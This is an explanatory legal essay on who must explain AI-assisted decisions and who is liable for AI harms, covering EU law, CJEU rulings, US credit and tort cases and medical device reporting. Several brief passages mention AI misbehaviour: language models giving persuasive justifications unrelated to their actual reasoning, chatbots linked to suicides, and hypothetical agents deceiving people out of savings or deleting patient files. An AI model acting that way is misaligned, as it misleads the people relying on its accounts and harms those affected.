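The right to an explanation already exists in law, in Article 86 of the AI Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where it sets another date, and it sets no other date for Article 86. The amendments of July 2026, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the article.

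The postponed rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not take effect until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Until then, Article 86 probably has nothing to apply to. A claimant could argue that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, but that list has little force until the classification rules take effect.

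Some people will wait even longer, because systems already on the market by then are exempt. The amendments' recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore buy a lending tool in 2029 that its maker first sold in November 2027, and use it without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### The older rights in data protection law

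The GDPR has applied since 2018, so none of these delays affects it. Its Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU reads it as a ban in principle that binds controllers even if nobody invokes it. A controller may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

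Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing. The two articles complement each other, because people cannot sensibly contest a decision without knowing its grounds.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer properly weighs the whole file, the decision normally falls outside Article 22, even if the file includes an AI score. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover that decision. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

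The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and Council were still negotiating them in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### SCHUFA: when the supplier takes the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender in Germany refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

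The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was automated, and it significantly affected the loan applicant, OQ, because banks refused almost every consumer loan application with an insufficient score, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings.

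The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender might owe her one but generally could not give it, because it lacked the information. Treating the score as a decision closed this gap by placing the duty on the agency, which had the information.

This is the opposite of the choice in Article 86, but SCHUFA was a controller. It collected data about people and scored them for its own business. A software company that runs a model for a bank is usually a processor, meaning a firm that handles personal data on a controller's instructions. The developer of a general-purpose model offered through an API is often a processor for its business customers too. Processors do not owe the affected person an explanation under Article 15, so the ruling applies to firms that sell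 judgements about people, but probably not to most firms that sell the software for making them.

Who owes the explanation also depends on how heavily the customer relies on the score. If a lender treats an agency's score as one factor among ten, the agency can fairly argue that it did not make the decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In the next case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency, not the phone operator, to explain the assessment. An Austrian court agreed in 2019 that the agency's answer was inadequate. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social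 and demographic data equal weight.

CK then tried to enforce that judgment, and a court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. According to the expert, this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. There were clear signs that the agency's earlier answer was wrong. The information it had given her showed very good credit standing, although the real assessment had led to a refusal over €10 a month.

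The CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency would also have to explain why the result it had reported to CK differed from the real one.

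The CJEU held that a controller need not disclose a trade secret directly to the person who asks for an explanation, but must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires weighing the interests in each case.

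An independent body can therefore compare the explanation with the actual calculation. This matters in a case like CK's, where the explanation was clear but did not match the result.

### The duty on lenders in the United States

US federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they may ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.

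The lender must give specific reasons even when another firm built the model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that they cannot identify the reasons for their decisions. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew this interpretive guidance.

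Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that relies on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors with the agency. American law thus leaves the lender to explain the decision and the agency to correct its data. In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the agency's score as a decision because it doubted that a lender could explain the score, whereas Regulation B makes the lender responsible for finding an explanation if it doesn't have one.

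The American duty is narrower in one respect, because under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Such a label would probably not satisfy the GDPR after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

### Developers and deployers in Colorado

Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, so it can still apply when a human makes the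 decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law extends to financial services and health care, and that its consumer rights resemble those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

Colorado's rewritten AI law makes the deployer responsible for informing the consumer. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the deployer's duties: give notice before using the tool, provide information within 30 days of an adverse outcome, keep records for at least three years, and, in certain circumstances, offer correction and meaningful human review. By the date the law takes effect, the state's attorney general must adopt rules on what the information provided after an adverse outcome must contain.

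ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that both the companies that build these tools and those that use them have transparency, disclosure and record-keeping obligations. The new law dropped the earlier law's general duty of care and annual impact assessments.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that if a tool discriminates unlawfully, the developer and the deployer can each be liable under existing law according to their relative fault. A contract cannot shield either from liability for its own violation. Affected people have less power to enforce the duty to explain. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law gives consumers no new right to sue, so an applicant who receives a useless explanation can complain to the state but cannot sue under this law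 for a better one.

### Can a deployer explain a model it did not build?

Article 86, Regulation B and the Colorado law all require the deployer to explain a decision, even if it rests on another firm's model. The usual defense of this rule is that the affected person needs the reasons for the decision, not an account of the model's inner workings. This is a response to the objection that only the developer could know why the model produced a particular output.

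Someone contesting a refusal mostly needs to know which facts counted, whether those facts were correct, and what would have changed the outcome. A list of a neural network's weights would be useless to them. A deployer can often find out what would have changed the outcome without the developer's help, by changing one fact at a time and running the system again. This requires access to the system and its inputs, but not to its weights.

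A deployer is less able to explain a decision by changing the facts and rerunning the model when the supplier keeps the inputs. The lender in SCHUFA received a finished score, so it had no facts to change. The developer may also have replaced the model before the person asks, in which case the deployer would be testing a different version from the one used in the decision. If the model is a language model, the deployer should not just ask it for its reasons, because it can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what produced its output. A deployer that passes this on may mislead the applicant without realising it.

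A person may also want to argue that the system is unreliable for people like them. The reasons for one decision will rarely show this, because it takes results for many people, which the provider or developer is more likely to have. Individual explanations can prompt discrimination suits against vendors, but plaintiffs will still need other evidence to win.

The deployer's difficulty is therefore mostly in getting access to inputs, records and old versions of the system, all of which a buyer can ask for before signing a contract. If a bank chooses to buy a lending tool without that access, its inability to explain its refusals is a poor excuse. A small firm with only one possible supplier deserves more sympathy, but the applicant still needs an answer.

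### One refused loan under each set of rules

In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator applies to a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank uses a software company's lending tool, which adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 600. One factor is a credit agency's score. Another is regular income, which a general-purpose language model assesses by reading bank statements. The model has misclassified payments from her clients as transfers between her own accounts.

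| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 90 | 150 | 60 |
| Credit agency's score | 210 | 240 | 30 |
| Time at current address | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| Existing debts | 130 | 125 | None (5 points better) |
| Total | 505 | 600 | 95 |

If the tool refuses her automatically, the bank owes her an explanation because it is the controller under the GDPR. It could tell her that the tool found little regular income in her statements, and that treating the client payments as income would have given her 190 points for that factor and a total of 605, enough for the loan. The bank can work this out by correcting the entries and running the tool again, if the tool records how the model classified each payment. She can also have the wrong entries corrected and contest the refusal.

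The credit agency's score probably doesn't count as a decision that the agency must explain to her. Even an average score would have left her with 535 points, so the bank did not draw strongly on it the way the German banks did. She can still ask the agency for the data it holds about her. If the software company and the model's developer only process her data for the bank, they normally owe her nothing directly.

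If a loan officer reads the file, takes the points into account and refuses her, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions probably no longer apply. Article 86 would give her a right to an explanation if she applied in 2028 and the tool was new or had changed significantly. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person takes the final decision. The directive gives no equivalent right to a job applicant rejected in the same way.

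In the United States, the bank could choose its reasons by comparing her points with the averages in the table, a method that the commentary on Regulation B accepts. The first reason would then be her regular income and the second the agency's score. The notice would not have to mention the misread payments. She would probably recognise that the first reason was wrong, because she knows what she earns, but she would have to find the cause herself. If she lived in Colorado and applied after the new law took effect, she could also ask for correction and human review in certain circumstances.

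She may well get her loan under any of these rules once someone corrects the entries. But the model will keep misreading other freelancers' statements until the bank or the software company reports the problem to the developer, and the duty to explain a decision to one applicant does not require either of them to report it.

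## How have North American courts divided responsibility so far?

In the United States and Canada, people harmed by AI are suing the firms that supplied or used it. Judges deciding which firms can be liable mostly rely on doctrines developed for machine parts, raw materials and human agents. In the US, much of this law is state law and varies somewhat between states. Courts there often follow the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

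Few cases have reached a final decision. Many rulings are on motions to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the judge to end the case at the start. The judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges are true, and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. A firm that loses this motion can still win at trial.

| Case | Defendant's place in the supply chain | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
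|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer of a chatbot | Final decision against the airline in 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Vendor of hiring software | Main claims survived motions to dismiss; no trial yet |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Chatbot company, and Google as an alleged component supplier | Most claims survived motions to dismiss in 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | Developer and deployer in one firm | Apparently still pending |
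| *California v. OpenAI Foundation* | Developer and deployer in one firm | Filed on 16 November 2026 |

### When is the maker of a part liable?

Under section 5 of the Restatement on product liability, the seller of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm, as when a flawed tyre bursts. In the second, the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration creates a defect that causes the harm. Otherwise, the seller of a sound component is not responsible for what others build with it.

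Most courts that have considered the question have not held the supplier liable, according to Fischer (2002) in *Product Liability*. Fischer, a law professor, thinks they are usually right, because suppliers would otherwise have to study every product their customers design, and the customers can normally prevent accidents more cheaply.

Two of Fischer's examples are relevant to AI. In *Beauchamp v. Russell*, a worker was clearing a jam in a box-stacking machine when its plates closed on him. The machine had no power, but air pressure remained in its lines. The court let a jury decide whether the maker of the air valve should have warned the machine's designer, because the valve maker was best placed to know about this danger and could have written one warning for all its customers. By contrast, courts have consistently refused to make the manufacturer of Teflon assess whether its plastic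 was suitable for medical implants. The company had developed Teflon for industry and sold only tiny amounts to implant makers, so a duty to research medical safety would have given it a good reason to stop selling to them.

A general-purpose model resembles both in part. Its tendency to state falsehoods confidently affects nearly every use, so the developer can study the problem once and warn everybody, as the valve maker could. The risk that it misreads the shorthand of nurses on one ward is closer to the Teflon problem, though less so if the developer has a large business selling to hospitals.

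When several firms have done substantial work on a product, Fischer prefers the three factors that a court used in *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* Ford had made a truck chassis, which another company turned into a garbage truck without a reversing alarm. The court considered which firm customarily installs such a device, which had more relevant expertise, and at what stage installation was most practical. It found Ford not liable because many trucks built on its chassis needed no alarm and the other company knew more about garbage trucks. Custom will help only a little with AI while the industry's practices are still changing, but expertise and practicality are useful factors.

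Fischer notes that component suppliers rarely take a substantial part in designing the finished product. If a developer only sells access to an API, it probably doesn't either. A developer that lends an integrator its engineers to write prompts and choose an alert threshold is much more exposed to liability.

### Warning the buyer instead of the user

A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California explained how several related defences work when a supplier is far up the supply chain from the person who gets hurt.

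The bulk supplier doctrine applies the component rule to raw materials. A seller of gravel is liable if the gravel is contaminated, but not if a manufacturer uses sound gravel for an unsuitable purpose. Under the sophisticated user defence, a supplier need not warn people whose training means they know, or should know, of a danger. In an earlier case, the defence protected a manufacturer of air-conditioning equipment that had not warned a certified technician about a common refrigerant.

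Neither defence quite fits a buyer that understands the danger but passes the product on to people who don't. California therefore has a sophisticated intermediary defence. To use it, the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a sufficiently sophisticated one, and must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn others. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how great the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning and how feasible it is to warn users directly.

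William Webb, a warehouseman, developed a fatal cancer after handling pipes made by Johns-Manville, then the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Special Electric had brokered some of the asbestos. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. The trial judge nevertheless ruled for Special Electric, partly because Johns-Manville already knew all about asbestos. The state supreme court held that the judge was wrong, because the evidence supported the verdict and a buyer's expertise alone did not give the supplier a complete defence.

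A model developer could reasonably argue that it warned the integrator and had no way to reach the patients, provided the warning described the actual weakness and the integrator was likely to act on it. A general statement that the model makes mistakes should count for much less. The comparison with raw materials such as gravel, which nobody designs, is also strained because a developer makes thousands of choices about how its model behaves.

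### Applying the component rule to AI

The legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila applies this case law to AI in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*. It divides the making of an AI system into programming, which includes the original training of a model, then fine-tuning and implementation. Different firms can carry out these stages or supply parts for them, such as labelled data. The article recommends that courts consider:

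- the relative expertise of the firms;
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the context in which the system is used;
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks;
- how far each firm participated in the outcome that caused harm.

The expertise and efficiency factors closely resemble those in *Verge*. They favor holding the developer responsible for a weakness that its training created in every copy of a model, the fine-tuner for badly chosen clinical data, and the integrator for an unsuitable alert threshold. The foreseeability factor prevents a developer from disclaiming responsibility for a use that it plainly expected.

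A list of factors is flexible but makes the result hard to predict. It also requires evidence about each stage, which a patient usually lacks. In a report for Mozilla (2025), Botero Arcila addresses this problem by combining shared liability for fault with better access to evidence and an easier burden of proof. In some cases, she would have courts and regulators apply product liability or another stricter rule.

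Another objection is that the component doctrine depends on being able to separate the component from the product after integration, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out. A tyre is still recognisable on a truck, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the integrator's instructions affect every answer. Comparing the original model with the modified one, as Hacker and Holweg propose, would only partly restore the separation.

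In the hospital example, the developer would probably not be liable if its model remained sound and the integrator never adjusted the threshold. If the developer's engineers had chosen that threshold with the integrator, they would have taken part in the design, and the developer could be liable even for a sound model. The fine-tuner is more exposed to liability, as it is under the EU directive, because, as Fischer notes, courts expect a component with only one use to be suitable for that use.

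### Google as a component supplier

The most important test of the component rule for AI so far is a lawsuit over the February 2024 suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

The founders had built an earlier language model, LaMDA, as engineers at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA because of its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024 it agreed to license the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

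In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claim against Google, which had argued that it made neither the app nor any part of it. The court held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the underlying model was first built at Google. The court held that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google a component supplier.

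The court also accepted that Google might have substantially participated in the integration, because the complaint alleged that the product could not have existed without Google's chips and infrastructure. The alleged defect was the chatbots' human-like behavior, which led Sewell to read too much into their words.

This part of the ruling is open to criticism, because supplying computing power, however essential, isn't obviously the same as helping to design a product. If it were, every large cloud platform would risk liability for its customers' applications. The court's discussion of a separate claim suggests a narrower reading. Garcia had also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. The court let this claim proceed too, citing internal Google research on the dangers of its models and the allegation that Google had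 tailored its services to Character Technologies. It distinguished a Supreme Court case in which Twitter had offered a terrorist group only what it offered everyone else. A provider that sells a customer only its standard cloud services could rely on that distinction.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No jury decided whether that was true, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Google and the founders as well as the chatbot company, and the defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

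The court then dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The 2025 ruling therefore shows that a supplier can struggle to have such a case against it dismissed early. It neither establishes that Google was liable nor binds other courts.

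### A software vendor as the employer's agent

American product liability law, like European law, offers little help to someone who loses a job opportunity. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the hiring platform of the software company Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

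US employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, such as a recruiter who rejects candidates for an employer. If Workday is the employers' agent, it can be directly liable for discrimination, even though it hired nobody itself.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, allowed part of the case to continue on this theory. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected another theory, that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disproportionately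 harms a protected group.

Lin distinguished applying an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Under this distinction, a firm that only stores applications in a database would not be an agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) defends the ruling against several objections.

One objection is that the employers can't control Workday's software because they can't inspect its rules. Chang replies that agency requires only a right of control, which the principal need not exercise. Employers can cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, and override individual results. This is correct, but most business customers can do the same with any software. If those powers are enough, the control requirement will exclude very few vendors, and whether a vendor counts as an agent will depend almost entirely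 on Lin's distinction between participating in a decision and applying someone else's criteria.

Another objection is that recent changes in federal law have removed the support for such claims. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and in January 2025 the federal employment commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang argues that the agent theory doesn't depend on either, because the word "agent" is in the statute and has an established meaning. So far, Workday has used the deference argument mainly to attack a different holding, that the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

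In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a nationwide group for the age claim, so other applicants could be notified and join. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The law firm Duane Morris reports that the court has also held that, under California law, a company performing employment functions as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

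The latest dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed certification of classes that it said would include millions of people, and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It argues that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

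The point about configuration may help Workday show that applicants' experiences differed too much for a single case. But it also supports Mobley's agency argument, because employers who could configure the software had some control over it. If applicants must each prove that the AI scored them, their claims will depend heavily on the records that Workday and its customers kept.

Even a complete victory for Mobley would not settle whether firms further up the supply chain are liable. An employer that buys screening software delegates part of its hiring to the vendor but not, at least directly, to the developer of a language model inside that software. The developer would therefore be much harder to treat as the employer's agent.

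### Can a firm blame the AI?

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its website chatbot told a customer. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

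The tribunal's decision is final, but it does not bind other courts, and no supplier of the chatbot was a party to the case. A customer can cite it to argue that a deployer is responsible for what its system tells people. It does not address whether the deployer could recover what it pays the customer from whoever built the system.

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that such laws do not settle how to allocate responsibility among users, developers and the system's design.

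AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or firms. In the hospital example, the integrator could not argue in a California court that the model had acted on its own, but it could still blame the developer's update. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen how the update would affect one fine-tuned version. An argument that an AI agent behaved unforeseeably may closely resemble an argument that it acted autonomously, and courts will have to distinguish the two.

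### When one firm is both developer and deployer

The suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT involve no comparable dispute between suppliers, because the same company trained the model, built the product and offers it to the public. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed that November, both in California state courts, families allege that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide. If a jury finds the product defective, the families don't need to prove whether the training or the app's design was to blame.

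These cases could still affect supply chains. If a court found a defect in a model's own behaviour, and not only in how an app presented it, plaintiffs could use the same reasoning against the developer when another firm builds that model into its product. A ruling based on ChatGPT's memory features or age checks would help them much less, because integrators usually design those parts themselves.

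*California v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns the developer's conduct before any customer is involved. The state's complaint followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. If a model causes harm during testing, there may be no integrator or deployer to share responsibility.

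### Should courts extend negligence?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, also called general-purpose models. Much legal scholarship on AI instead favours strict liability or product liability.

Part of the argument is that these models have too many uses for rules designed around consumer products. Product liability may not cover a model that a company uses only internally or releases as open source. Negligence applies to careless conduct of any kind, so it could cover the testing that California complains about. Negligence also gives more weight to benefits that the developer can't charge for. A developer that has to pay for every harm but earns only part of the benefit might hold back a model that is good for society overall.

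Ramakrishnan would extend negligence in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. American courts are usually reluctant to compensate pure economic loss in negligence cases, partly because one mistake can cost many people money. Under this proposal, someone could have a claim if an AI agent took their savings by deception, but probably not if they lost money through an ordinary bad forecast.

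Second, courts would adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the first drive, a court may let the jury infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer a developer's carelessness in the same way. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer.

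This would help people who can't obtain a developer's internal records. It would work best for striking failures, such as an agent that deletes a hospital's patient files. It would help less with the missed alert in the hospital example, for the same reason that the missed alert would rarely count as an obvious malfunction under the EU directive.

The proposal also works better against one firm than against several. When a model misbehaves inside an integrator's product, a court may be able to infer that someone was careless, but not who. The developer can blame the integrator's instructions, and the integrator can blame the model. Courts would need another rule for these cases, perhaps one requiring each firm to produce evidence about its own part. Without one, the doctrine would help most in suits like those against OpenAI, where the plaintiff already knows which firm to blame.

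Supporters of product liability raise a different objection, that a plaintiff should not have to prove carelessness at all. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that the massive scale at which AI can cause harm justifies treating it as a product. The malfunction doctrine narrows the gap between the two positions, since it excuses the plaintiff from much of the proof of carelessness in the clearest cases. They still differ when a developer took every reasonable precaution but released a harmful model. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer should win if it can convince the jury of its care, and the injured person would then have to bear the loss or find another defendant.

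Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule will be enough. A developer that investigates a new risk creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it, so fear of lawsuits can discourage the research that everyone else depends on. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing risks. Integrators face a similar problem. If the maker of a ward-alert product tests a new version of the model and finds a weakness, its report could become evidence against it unless it fixes the product or stops selling it.

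## What does medical device law show about reporting and correcting failures?

Fear of lawsuits can discourage a firm from investigating its own product. Medical device makers have less choice, because the EU and the United States both require them to report serious failures to a regulator and correct unsafe products. These rules already cover AI products such as the ward alert in the hospital example. The integrator sells that product for a medical purpose under its own name, so it is the manufacturer and has nearly all these duties.

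### What the manufacturer must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, took effect in May 2021. Under Article 87, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it finds that its device caused the incident, or that this is reasonably possible. A serious incident is a malfunction, a loss of performance or a similar fault that led to death or serious harm to health, or might have done so. The latest date for the report depends on the severity:

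| Event | Latest date, counted from when the manufacturer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The AI Act's reporting rules follow much the same pattern, including the option of sending an incomplete report first. But under the device rules, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. This matters for AI because a missed alert rarely has an obvious cause, and without this rule an integrator could delay reporting until it had ruled out every other explanation.

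Under Article 89, the manufacturer must then investigate without delay and send the authority a final report with its conclusions and any corrective action. The authority monitors the investigation and can demand documents, intervene or start its own investigation. This oversight gives some protection against a manufacturer that blames the nurses too quickly, provided the authority has staff who understand the product.

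A manufacturer that has reason to believe its device breaches the rules must immediately fix, withdraw or recall it. Unless the matter is urgent, the manufacturer must tell the authority before it takes safety measures on devices already in use. It must also send users a field safety notice that explains the malfunction, its risks and what to do. These notices are available in a public database. One patient's injury can therefore lead to a warning for every hospital with the same product, which a compensation claim would not achieve.

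The injured patient gets much less. The notice goes to the device's users, who on a ward are the staff. Nobody has to tell the patient what the investigation found. If the authority believes a device caused damage, European Union law requires it, on request, to help the patient obtain documents showing how the manufacturer met the safety rules. The authority can decline if courts ordinarily handle such disclosure. The documents may help a claim, but they would not show what the product did on the night of the injury.

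Article 10(16) requires manufacturers to have sufficient financial cover for their potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk, its type and the size of the firm. The use of firm size is open to criticism, because a small integrator's product can injure as many patients as a large one's. The revised Product Liability Directive does not require software makers in general to have such cover, so a patient with a good claim against a small software company might still recover nothing.

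### Where complaints go

Importers and distributors must keep a register of complaints and immediately tell the manufacturer about any suspected incident they hear of. A hospital that complains to the local distributor can therefore expect the integrator, as the manufacturer, to hear about it.

The chain of information ends with the manufacturer. Its quality system must cover how it selects and controls suppliers, but the regulation puts no matching duty on a supplier whose product is not a device. A general-purpose model is not a device, so its developer need not investigate a complaint or warn its other customers unless a contract requires it.

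Another gap is that Article 87 only requires member states to encourage hospitals and patients to report incidents, although some states, including Germany, require hospitals to do so. If the authority receives a report, it must inform the manufacturer, which must either file its own report or explain why the incident is not serious. The authority can reject that explanation.

### Failures that show up only in statistics

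Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents or known side effects if the increase could upset the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Looking for such increases also suits missed alerts well, although the rule does not fit them perfectly because they are not exactly side effects and can be very serious.

Suppose the ward product's documented miss rate is 8% of deteriorating patients, and an update raises it to 15%. A hospital with 20 such patients in a month would expect 1.6 misses and get 3. Even at the old rate, it would see 3 or more in about one month out of five, so it has little reason for suspicion. If the integrator combines data from ten such hospitals, it would expect 16 misses among 200 patients and find 30. At the old rate, the probability of 30 or more is less than one in a thousand.

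The manufacturer is therefore the right firm to do the monitoring for this kind of fault. But it can count missed alerts only if the hospitals tell it which patients deteriorated, because the product has no record of alerts it failed to raise.

### Who becomes the manufacturer after a change?

Under Article 16, another firm takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells a device under its own name, changes the device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. A distributor or importer that rebrands a device can avoid these duties by agreeing with the manufacturer that the label will name the manufacturer as responsible. The AI Act is less clear about the effect of such agreements.

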